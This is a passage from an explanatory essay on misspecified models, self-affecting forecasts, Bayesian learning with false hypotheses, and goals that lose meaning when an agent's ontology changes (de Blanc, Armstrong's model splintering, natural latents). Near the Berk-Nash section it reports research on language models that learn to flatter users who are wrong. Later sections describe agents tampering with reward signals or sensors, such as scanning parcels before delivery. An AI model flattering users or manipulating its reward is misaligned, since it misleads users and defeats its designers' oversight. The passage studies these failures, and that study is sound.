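Here M(u, i) is the state a model reaches after intervention i in situation u. The map τ_U translates outside situations into the abstract model, and Beckers and colleagues use the translation that minimizes the error. An error of zero means the abstraction is exact. The user chooses d and can give no weight to variables that don't matter to the decision. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) also calls the mismatch between the two routes the abstraction error.

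Beckers and colleagues average the error over the outside situations when the probabilities of those situations are known. They also define the probability that the error reaches a chosen size, for users who can tolerate small errors but not large ones. Another version averages over the different ways of carrying out the same abstract intervention.

The same model can look very different under these measures. Suppose an abstract model predicts a 10 percent risk whenever a doctor sets total cholesterol to Medium, and nine out of ten doctors do this through HDL. The worst-case error is 70 percentage points, but the average error is 7. The probability of an error of at least 50 points is 10 percent.

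A small worst-case error guarantees that the abstraction is nearly right for every permitted action in every situation, which matters when a single failure would be unacceptable. But one extreme case can make the worst-case error uninformative, as with the value-loss bounds. Beckers and colleagues describe setting a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Nobody heats a room this way, and a heater with a fan usually spreads the warmth fairly evenly. It is more useful to average the error, weighting each way of heating the room by its likelihood.

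The average applies only while people keep acting the same way. If a planner searches for the cheapest way to raise total cholesterol, and the cheapest diet raises LDL, the error grows from an average of 7 points to 70.

### When people expect the policy

In economics, a policy can change the behaviour that a model describes. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), considered forecasting models of the form

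y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

where y is the state of the economy, x includes government policy, ε is random shocks and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. Economists compared policies by feeding different values of x into the model while holding θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises how people decide what to buy, produce and invest, which depends on what they expect the government to do. A new policy can therefore change θ.

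A model that forecasts well is still open to this objection. Lucas pointed out that forecasters often re-estimated their equations and adjusted them to offset recent errors. These corrections kept short-term forecasts accurate even as θ drifted, but they didn't show how θ would respond to an untried policy.

His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose prices have been rising by 2 percent a year and then rise by 5 percent. Sellers can't tell how much of the increase is general, so they mistake part of it for higher demand for their own goods and produce more. If each point of unexpected inflation adds half a percent to output (an invented figure), output rises by 1.5 percent. Data from many such years would show a stable relationship between inflation and output. But if the government keeps inflation at 5 percent, sellers come to expect it and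 the extra output disappears. "Set inflation to 5 percent" is ambiguous in the same way as "set total cholesterol to Medium", because the effect depends on whether people expect the inflation.

Lucas also estimated how large the error could be for a tax credit on business investment. Earlier researchers had assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent. If firms know it is temporary, they have a reason to invest while it lasts. In Lucas's simple model, switching on a credit that is typically available for one year and then unavailable for five has about 4.5 times the effect that the permanent assumption implies. Lucas expected a smaller multiple under more realistic assumptions about delays. The general argument doesn't establish how much θ will change in a given case.

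Lucas thought economists could still evaluate a policy if the government follows a stable rule that people understand, because an economist can then work out what people will expect and how they will respond. He saw no comparable way to predict the effects of one-off measures or policies that rely on fooling people.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Publishing a forecast can have the same effect as a policy. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads each morning. The main road takes 10 minutes and the back road takes 20, plus one minute on either road for every 50 drivers using it. If a map sends everyone down the main road, their trip takes 30 minutes, while the empty back road would take 20. If the map sends everyone down the back road the next day, their trip takes 40 minutes, while the main road would take 10.

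Wentworth's proposal to randomise works well here. If the map sends each driver down the main road with probability 0.75, about 750 drivers take it and 250 take the back road. Both trips last about 25 minutes, so a forecast of 25 minutes for each road remains correct after people act on it, which makes it a fixed point. The result is also a Nash equilibrium, because no driver can save time by switching.

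Randomising the recommendations helps because no one reacts to the one drawn by making it wrong. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* also describes a hypothetical troll in the transport department who checks the traffic map and closes roads to make it wrong. Randomising the recommendations doesn't help if the troll can see them before acting.

A fixed point may also be worse than another outcome. With 625 drivers on the main road and 375 on the back road, the average trip would take 24.4 minutes instead of 25. But the main road would then be five minutes faster, so drivers who saw this on the map would switch to it.

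*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem back to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that correct forecasts can exist even when they influence the outcome, but they didn't show how to find such forecasts.

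Perdomo proves that a forecaster who randomises can always efficiently find forecasts that pass a chosen collection of tests, even if a tiny change in the forecast causes a large change in the outcome. Suppose an event happens exactly when its published probability is below 50 percent. No single forecast is right, but if the forecaster picks 49 or 50 percent at random, the event will happen about half the time, so the forecasts are close to correct on average. The event still always follows a forecast of 49 percent and never one of 50, but the chosen tests may not include a check of each forecast separately.

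A forecast can pass every chosen test and still be poor. Suppose a bank's depositors react to forecasts so that its probability of failure equals whatever number the forecaster publishes. A forecast of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, since banks with this forecast fail half the time, but it is no better than a coin toss. A forecast of zero would also come true, and the bank would survive. Perdomo distinguishes a stable forecast, which no alternative beats on the data the stable forecast produces, from an optimal one, which has the smallest error when each forecast is judged on the data it would itself produce. The 50 percent forecast is stable but has the largest expected squared error of any forecast the bank could receive. A commenter on Wentworth's post had also warned that a mapmaker who ignores a map's influence on the world could cause catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecies.

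Such feedback can also make a model more accurate. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by MacKenzie and Millo on the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which became more accurate because traders used it. Shared models can amplify losses, as they did for quantitative funds in August 2007. The paper argues that institutions should respond to these effects continuously rather than look for an equilibrium.

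A limitation of Perdomo's method supports this advice. The method learns from repeated forecasts, and halving its error takes about four times as many observations. People must keep responding to each forecast in the same way while it learns, but Lucas's sellers would change their responses as they learned what to expect.

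## Learning when every available hypothesis is false

A Bayesian agent can only move probability among the hypotheses it started with, as the navigation program did while the truck waited at the bridge. If all of them are false, more data usually make the agent almost certain of one of them, and its own actions may keep producing evidence for that hypothesis.

### The closest false hypothesis

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a hypothesis Q is from the true distribution P:

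D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is the average amount by which an observation's log probability under P exceeds its log probability under Q, measured in units called nats. It is zero only if Q and P are the same.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions, a Bayesian with a false model ends up confining their probability to a particular set of hypotheses, typically those with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models too flexible to describe with a finite list of parameters.

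Suppose an agent observes flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.6, and initially gives each a probability of one half. Every head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6, and every tail multiplies them by 4/7. The divergence from the truth is 0.087 nats for 0.3 and 0.020 nats for 0.6, so each flip raises the log odds of 0.6 by about 0.067 nats on average. The odds in favour of 0.6, which is also false, are about 800 to 1 after 100 flips with 50 heads and about 10²⁹ to 1 after 1,000 flips with 500 heads.

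These odds depend heavily on luck. They are only 1.5 to 1 with 45 heads in 100 flips, but over 400,000 to 1 with 55. About 14 percent of the time, there are 44 heads or fewer, so the evidence favours 0.3.

An agent's confidence is therefore no sign that its model is sound. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another, and the agent settles on 0.6 because it is less wrong than 0.3. An agent that believes in 0.6 would accept a bet that wins 70p on heads and loses £1 on tails. It expects to gain 2p per flip, but on average it loses 15p. The losses don't change its belief, because 0.3 is even further from the observed share of heads. A separate check of the model against the data would expose the error, since 500 heads in 1,000 flips is more than six standard deviations below the 600 it expects.

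The agent can be just as confident when neither hypothesis is better. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a fair coin and two hypotheses that put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8, which are equally far from the truth. If 55 of 100 flips land on one side, the odds for the hypothesis favoring that side exceed a million to one, and a split at least that uneven happens 37 percent of the time. As the flips continue, the favored hypothesis keeps switching. Berk had also found that the probabilities need not converge.

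### When Bayes does worse than its best hypothesis

Even ordinary regression can violate the conditions of the theorems that extend Berk's result. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated an outcome that depends on four variables and fitted linear models that could use up to 50. The models all assume the same amount of noise at every data point, but half the simulated points had no noise and the rest had twice the average variance.

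The model with the right four variables was still the best available, both in divergence and in squared prediction error. But the agent favoured much larger models, and over the first 100 observations its squared error was about three times that of the best model. It also underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but more slowly when the models could use up to 100 variables. The method worked very well when the noise really was the same everywhere.

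The agent went wrong because it predicts with an average of its hypotheses. The large models nearly agree at the noiseless points and disagree elsewhere, so their average is precise only at those points. That average matches the uneven noise better than any single model can, so Bayes' rule favors the large models. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about the logarithmic score, but fails someone who needs a good estimate of the outcome.

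Their remedy, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power η, known as the learning rate:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h)^η P(h)

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. One version of SafeBayes picks the value of η for which a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs would have best predicted each next observation. This avoids rewarding an average of hypotheses for fitting the data well when none of the individual hypotheses does. In the simulation with uneven noise, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as it did with even noise, which is reasonable when half the points carry little information. It did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data to cause problems, and they leave open how often real data cause them.

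A lower learning rate doesn't stop the agent with the coin from becoming certain of 0.6. With η = 0.5, it becomes certain half as fast, and the odds after 100 flips are about 28 to 1 instead of 800 to 1. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) that once the agent's beliefs have concentrated, the learning rate hardly affects its predictions. SafeBayes helps in the regression because the beliefs there are still spread over many models.

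Scientists don't become surer of a theory each time the same measurement contradicts it. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cosmology, whose standard model implies an expansion rate for the universe that conflicts with measurements. The paper proposes an alternative to Bayes' rule that weights the hypotheses so that their weighted average predicts well. For the fair coin, a weight of one third on 0.3 and two thirds on 0.6 predicts heads with probability 0.5, and the weights stay near these values however long the flips continue. If one hypothesis is true, the method concentrates on it, as Bayes' rule would.

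This method has no simple rule for revising the weights when a new observation arrives. It also can't match a true probability outside the range of its hypotheses. If the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the method still can't predict more than 60 percent, because no weighted average of 0.3 and 0.6 can exceed 0.6. Bervoets, Faure and Renou find that a learner in Berk's setting may benefit from departing from Bayes' rule.

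### Errors that the agent's own actions confirm

An agent that acts on its beliefs influences which data it sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium in which the beliefs and the data support each other. The agent's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only the available hypotheses that diverge least from the truth. The divergence weights each action by how often the strategy takes it, so errors about untried actions don't count. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

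One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the next one. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, and the feedback has no effect. The instructor, however, believes that the next performance equals the last one plus the effect of the feedback and some noise. Suppose the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest. An unusual performance tends to precede a more ordinary one, so students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average after criticism and get worse by 0.8 after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm.

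The instructor therefore starts criticising good performances too, although this damages their reputation. If the damage is 1.8 times the amount by which the performance was above average, the instructor ends up criticising 84 percent of performances. Criticism then seems to add 0.29 standard deviations and praise seems to subtract 1.5, so the new data still support the policy. The instructor would discover that feedback has no effect if they also estimated how much of one performance carries over to the next, or if they praised and criticised at random.

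Trying every action doesn't always correct a false belief, though. In another example, a seller can charge £2 and sell 34 units, or charge £10 and sell 2. The seller believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but underestimates how steep the line can be, so no line the seller considers fits the sales at both prices. In equilibrium, the seller charges £10 in one period out of 36, expecting to take about £67 at either price, but takes only £20 on average at £10. The belief survives because most of the data come from the £2 price and largely determine which line fits best. If the seller stopped charging £10, the line that best fits the remaining data would predict takings of £100 at that price, and the seller would try it again.

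*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) applies the same equilibrium to planners in Markov decision processes. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use it to explain why language models trained on human approval agree with users who are wrong. Suppose people approve of 60 percent of agreeable answers and 80 percent of honest ones. In their theory, the language model learns under the false assumption that these two rates add up to 100 percent. If it always agrees, it gets 60 percent approval, which under that assumption means honesty would get only 40 percent, so it keeps agreeing. If it is always honest, it gets 80 percent approval and stays honest.

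This trap disappears only if approval of agreeable answers drops below 50 percent, so rewarding honesty more than agreement isn't enough. Xu and colleagues report that six families of language models behaved as the theory predicts, but the theorem assumes that a model's beliefs have this simple form.

An agent can keep a false belief even if its hypotheses include the truth. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show this in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* for an agent learning how an outcome depends on its own choices. Suppose a firm that advertises at level x sells 10 + 2x on average, and the advertising costs x²/2. The best choice is x = 2, which gives an average profit of 12. If the firm believes it will sell 11 + x, it chooses x = 1 and expects to sell 12. It does sell 12 on average, so the data don't contradict its belief, and its average profit stays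 at 11.5.

As the firm's beliefs settle, its spending varies less, and it learns less from the data about what a different amount would do. Kaji and colleagues prove that, for almost all possible values of the true parameters, an agent like this has no chance of fully learning the truth. The proof requires the agent's choices to respond smoothly to its beliefs, including to changes of belief that its current data can't test. The firm could avoid the problem by deliberately varying its spending, but that has a cost, as it did for the vending machines in Parikh and colleagues' simulations.

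### Small worlds and new possibilities

An agent could escape a false model by adding the missing hypothesis, but only if it can think of that hypothesis. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms, starts from a complete list of the possible states of the world. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if they assigned a single probability to every event and maximised expected utility. Savage knew that nobody can list every state in full detail, and he described people as deciding within a "small world", an abstraction of a far more detailed "grand world".

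Outcomes that look final in the small world are still uncertain in the grand world, and this can distort the small world's probabilities. Suppose a customer can choose between a voucher for free delivery if it snows tomorrow and one for free delivery if it doesn't. The customer thinks snow has a 40 percent chance, but a delivery is worth twice as much in snow, so the snow voucher is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the other is worth 0.6. In a small world where a delivery always has the same value, choosing the snow voucher makes sense only if snow is more likely than not. Savage had no practical test for finding small worlds free of this problem.

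Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013) proposes a rule for an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent reduces the probabilities of its old possibilities by the same factor to make room for the new one, so their relative odds don't change. The navigation program had reached 23 percent for a clear road and 77 percent for a congested one. If it learns that bridges can be too low and gives that explanation 50 percent, the others fall to 11.5 and 38.5 percent. The rule doesn't determine the 50 percent figure, which matters most for the truck.

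Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that a new possibility can rightly change the odds between old ones. For example, a dispatcher sees a truck stopped on an empty road and concludes that the driver is probably careless. Then someone mentions low bridges. A careful driver would stop at one, so the odds between "careful" and "careless" should change. A defender of the rule that keeps old odds fixed could reply that it covers only the cases the dispatcher originally had in mind, where no bridge is in the way, and that the old odds still hold for those. But the dispatcher needs odds that cover all cases, including those with a bridge, and the restricted rule doesn't provide them.

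### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also prepare for possibilities it hasn't described in detail. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes ambiguity from misspecification. Under ambiguity, an agent has a set of distributions and trusts that the truth is among them. Under misspecification, it doesn't trust this, an attitude Formenti likens to knowing that one has described only a small world. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's rule for ambiguity, from 1989, is to choose the action a that has the highest expected utility under the worst distribution in the set C:

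max over a of min over p in C of E_p[u(a)]

A cautious agent that knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6 would refuse a bet that wins 70p on heads and loses £1 on tails, because at 0.3 the bet loses an average of 49p per flip. The confident Bayesian accepted that bet. But the cautious agent would also refuse a bet that wins £1.40 on heads and loses £1 on tails, and so forgo an average gain of 20p per flip if the coin is fair. It forgoes more the wider the range is, unless it can ask someone for help.

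Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning, on this rule in a series of posts that began in 2020. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. A hypothesis might give the driving time on the ring road and put no limits on what happens on Mill Street. An agent can therefore have a true hypothesis without a complete model of the world, and it can still learn by comparing such hypotheses. Naive updating can make a worst-case planner abandon a plan it had judged best beforehand. To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel's update rule keeps track of the utility at stake under observations that didn't occur.

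Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) lets an adversary choose any distribution in the true set at every step, even in response to the agent's past actions. The paper bounds how far the agent falls short of the best payoff that the true set guarantees. The bounds aren't tight, and the paper doesn't show that the method can run in a reasonable time. One of the agent's sets must still contain the truth, and a range of 0.3 to 0.6 doesn't if the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time.

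Formenti also uses a softer version of worst-case planning, which considers distributions outside the original set but penalises them for their distance from it. Formenti proves that players who fear misspecification can still settle on false beliefs when they see only part of what happens, because nothing they observe in play contradicts those beliefs. More informative feedback reduces the number of such outcomes, but greater aversion to uncertainty doesn't always do so.

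### Noticing a change and converging on the truth

The truth may also change while the agent is learning. Suppose the fair coin has produced 500 heads in 1,000 flips, and someone then replaces it with one that lands heads 30 percent of the time. The hypothesis of 0.3 is now exactly right, but the Bayesian typically needs about 360 more flips just to return to even odds. This delay grows with the number of flips before the change, so if the change comes after 10,000 flips, the Bayesian needs about 3,600.

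Kummerfeld and Danks (2013) prove in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference* that a large class of methods can't avoid this problem. A method is consistent if its estimate converges on the truth given unlimited data from a stable world. It is diligent if, after the truth changes, some fixed amount of new data gives it a chance of finding the new truth, however much old data it has seen. Averaging all measurements is consistent but not diligent. An average of only the last 100 is diligent, but it keeps fluctuating even in a stable world.

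Except in unusual cases, no statistical method can be both consistent and certain to detect a change within a fixed time. A consistent method must eventually treat any short run of odd results as chance, because a stable world sometimes produces such runs. Once it has enough old data, it will treat the first results after a real change the same way. The exceptions are cases where some observation would be impossible without a change, as in a process with no randomness or measurement error. A consistent method may still detect every change eventually, but the delay has no upper limit.

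Bayesian agents could include hypotheses about when the truth changes, but the number of these grows very quickly. With two possible models and a possible switch every day, there are about 10³⁰ histories after 100 days.

Kummerfeld and Danks illustrate the danger with the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador. Scientists estimated the number of fish from the catch for a given effort, assuming the two were proportional. The estimates were accurate from 1962 to 1974. Then better technology and local knowledge made the fish easier to catch, and the shrinking population gathered in dense pockets. If the number of fish halves but they become twice as easy to catch, the catch for a given effort stays the same. Two scientific surveys found far fewer fish, but the scientists averaged them with the catch-based estimates, and the result was still much too high. The fishery collapsed in 1992, and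 the cod population fell to less than 1 percent of its original size.

The choice between consistency and diligence depends on whether missing a change does more harm than reacting to one that hasn't happened. The scientists could have avoided this choice by adding fishing technology and the distribution of the fish to their model, so that it held both before and after 1974. But a model with new variables needs data on them, and scientists have seldom collected data on variables their old model left out.

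## Goals stated in concepts that no longer apply

A more detailed model can improve an agent's predictions and still leave it without a usable goal. Suppose the delivery firm's planning program earns a point for every parcel it delivers. Drivers have always handed parcels to someone at the door, so the program's model needs only two states for a parcel, "on the van" and "delivered". Then the firm starts leaving parcels in lockers at petrol stations. The program learns a new model that includes lockers, and it now predicts each parcel's location more accurately than before. But the old goal doesn't determine whether a parcel in a locker earns a point.

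### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's goal is often a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in the agent's ontology. If the agent replaces its ontology, the function may not assign numbers to the new states, and the agent can't plan until it has worked out how to value them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them.

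A goal's concepts can stop applying without any prediction failing, so an agent that watches only for prediction errors can miss the problem. Stating every goal in terms of fundamental physics would avoid some of these crises, but people don't know what they want in those terms. Wentworth's *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes human goals as depending on latent variables, which are parts of a person's model of the world that the person infers rather than observes directly, such as whether a friend is happy. A different model may have no corresponding variable.

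### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposes a way to translate a goal from an agent's old ontology, O₀, to a new one, O₁. The agent's utility function U is defined on O₀. The agent looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and values the new state at the old states' average utility, weighted by those probabilities. If a parcel in a locker corresponds to "delivered" with probability 0.7 and "on the van" with probability 0.3, it is worth 0.7 points.

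To choose φ, the agent compares the two models' predictions. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, a matrix Tˣ that gives the probabilities of the next state after action x, and a matrix A that gives the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The agent also needs a map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. As in Rubenstein and colleagues' test for causal models, two routes should lead to the same answer, though here only approximately. Applying T₁ˣ directly should give nearly the same result as translating the state into the old ontology, applying T₀ˣ and translating back, and the same should hold with the two models exchanged. The translated models should also predict the same sensor readings. The agent therefore picks φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

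Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which must be a slip, because those matrices can't in general be multiplied.)

The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A computer search from random starting points found several locally best solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

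| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Chance of returning to the same cell after translation there and back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 28% |
| 4 | 3 | 72% |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 100% |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc also notes that translating to the new model and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the ends, but the middle cell is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours than as itself.

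The right end is an easy goal because the agent can see when it has reached it. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the same φ would give new cell 2 a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the agent would go to cell 2. But the old second cell was both second from the left and third from the right, and in the longer corridor these are different cells. The method picks one without detecting the ambiguity.

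The method also can't carry over a distinction that makes no difference to either model's predictions. Suppose the firm has to deliver an original painting and not a perfect copy, and no sensor reading or action in the agent's models distinguishes the two. Swapping them in the translation leaves the sum of divergences unchanged, so the agent may end up with the goal of delivering the copy.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it works only for models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. It assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. He leaves open what to do when the sensors or actions change, when the two models use different time steps, or when the world is continuous, and he invites others to work on the problem.

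### Goals about sensor readings

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensory input, since the possible inputs stay the same when the agent changes its model. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, has a goal of this kind: it tries to maximise the numbers that arrive through a reward channel. The delivery firm could similarly award a point each time a driver scans a parcel as delivered. Lockers would then cause no confusion, because drivers would still scan the parcels they leave there.

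De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory to define an agent's goal by its reward signal, because the people who build the agent care about what it does to the world, and the signal is only a proxy for that. An agent that can influence the signal directly may do so. For example, a delivery agent rewarded for scanning parcels might scan them all before the van leaves the depot. How much this matters depends on the agent's options. A thermostat can't tamper with its thermometer, so a goal about the reading works well enough. A capable planner with many possible actions is more likely to find one that changes the reading without changing what it measures.

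A sensory goal can also stop applying. If the firm buys new scanners that report different codes, someone still has to translate the goal. De Blanc's method also relies on sensors, but only to match the states of one model to those of the other, so the goal itself can still be about the world.

### Rubes and bleggs

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, studies a broader version of the problem, which he calls model splintering. He illustrates it with two imaginary kinds of object from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. As long as every object is one or the other, a factory robot can sort them by colour, texture or shape with the same result. But if a furred red cube arrives, sorting it by texture gives a different result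 from sorting it by colour or shape.

Armstrong describes a model by its features F, the set of environments E in which it is valid and the probabilities Q it assigns. A new model refines the old one if it covers at least the same environments and does at least as well there, by a chosen standard of accuracy and simplicity. A map q takes new environments to the old ones they correspond to, usually by dropping the added detail. For example, the van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by adding a feature for the space a gas's molecules take up, and q drops that feature.

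Suppose the old reward R counts red objects. A refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new model that agrees with it wherever the old model applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

In the factory's original environment, a reward that counts smooth objects passes this test too, and so does any weighted average of the two. They part ways on new objects:

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Average of the two |
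|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth red cube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furred blue egg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furred red cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Smooth blue egg | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Armstrong says that a refinement splinters a reward if the reward has no natural refactoring in the new model, or has several that disagree. A concept splinters if a reward for applying it correctly would splinter. "Delivered" splinters when the lockers arrive because "has left the van" and "is in the customer's hands", which used to coincide, no longer always do. Armstrong's historical example is honour, which once seemed a single thing to people in many cultures and now looks like a loose collection that includes reputation, integrity, chastity and revenge.

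More detail doesn't always cause splintering. If the robot learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, but every object in either colour is a smooth cube, all the natural refactorings still agree.

Features that never varied in training cause a further difficulty. A program that learns to tell happy people from sad ones might count smiling robots as a success, because all of its examples were people and it never had to distinguish them from anything else. Armstrong suggests also penalising situations whose features differ from those in training, but he thinks this is probably too strict on its own, since it would penalise even a change in the date. He would loosen it by listing features that are free to vary, which again requires someone to know which ones matter.

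### Splintering as an alarm

A standard learning agent can replace its theory of physics without registering anything unusual. When AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics, it shifts probability from programs that reproduce classical observations to programs that reproduce quantum ones. It shifts probability between programs after every observation, and nothing in its algorithm marks this shift as special. It would use the same arithmetic to lower a hypothesis about a coin's bias from 99 percent to 1 percent. AIXI doesn't need to detect the change in physics because its goal is about its reward channel, but an agent with a goal about atoms does.

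Armstrong therefore proposes that an agent check for splintering whenever it refines its model, and treat any splintering as a warning. Suppose the robot discovers that its training objects contained palladium or vanadium, which neither it nor its designers had noticed. If metal and colour always went together in training but not in the wider world, the reward has splintered, and the robot can detect that its situation differs from training. The check could also detect sensor tampering. In training, an object's real colour always matched the colour its detector reported. Once the robot's model allows the two to differ, "count red objects" and "count reports of red" become competing refactorings of the reward.

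An agent could also use the alarm to decide how cautious to be. Many cautious methods have a setting for the degree of caution but no good rule for choosing it. Armstrong proposes that an agent should become more conservative when its reward splinters, and very conservative when it splinters a lot. The agent could ask a human which refactoring to use, steer towards situations in which the refactorings agree, or judge each plan by the refactoring that scores it lowest. Under the last rule, the delivery program gives no credit for a parcel in a locker and sends the driver to the door. Like other worst-case planning, this can be too cautious, since many customers may prefer the locker.

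An agent has to compare its new model with the one it was trained on, not just with the previous version. Suppose colour and shape coincide in a robot's training environment, and the robot first extends the goal "count red" to a wider world in which it still sees only colour. When it later learns to see shape, "count red" carries over easily and nothing seems ambiguous. A direct comparison with the training environment would have revealed that the reward might have been for counting cubes. An agent trained on the video game CoinRun faced a similar ambiguity because the coin was always at the end of the level in training.

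Something also has to trigger the check. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may label a white cat a dog without ever changing its model. Armstrong's definition of refinement covers this case because it includes moves to a wider set of environments, but a classifier that doesn't detect the move will never run the check.

### What counts as natural

How well the alarm works depends on the words "natural" and "simple" in the definition. Armstrong first considers leaving them out, so that a reward splinters whenever two refactorings disagree about something that has any chance of occurring. Every reward would then splinter all the time, because when one more ordinary rube arrives, "count red objects" and "count red objects except that one" fit all the old data equally well but disagree about the new rube. He therefore requires that a natural refactoring have a simple definition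 in terms of the features, and that the features themselves be simple. He admits that these terms are loose and leaves open how much disagreement the definition should tolerate.

Whether a reward splinters can depend on which features the robot uses. Suppose one robot records an object's colour and texture. For this robot, "red" and "smooth" are equally simple, so a furred red cube splinters the reward. A second robot records texture and whether the object's colour and texture form a familiar pair, meaning red with smooth or blue with furred. The two robots have the same information, because each can work out the other's features. But for the second robot, "smooth" is a single feature, while "red" has to be defined as "smooth and familiar, or furred and unfamiliar". If simple means using one feature, the second robot has only one natural refactoring, so it classifies the furred red cube as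 a blegg without flagging a problem.

Most people would reply that colour is a real property of the object and familiarity isn't. To use that reply in a definition, a designer needs a standard for good concepts that doesn't depend on the agent's language.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell propose such a standard in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent variable, whatever it is, contains all the information in hers.

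The answer combines two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything that the observations have in common, so that they are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ satisfies redundancy if either observation alone is enough to determine it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions. Measuring either region gives the temperature very precisely, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region provide almost no further information about the other.

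The main theorem is that any variable M that satisfies mediation determines any variable R that satisfies redundancy. Once M is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of R computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. If M left R uncertain, say 90 percent likely to be "hot" and 10 percent "cold", the two values would differ 18 percent of the time. But they are always equal, so M must determine R completely.

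Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent variables fully explain the link between the observations (the mediation condition). If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's therefore determines it. The converse also holds. Alice's variable is certain to be translatable only if she could compute it from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone (the redundancy condition), because Bob could use either observation as his variable, and either one trivially accounts for what the two share.

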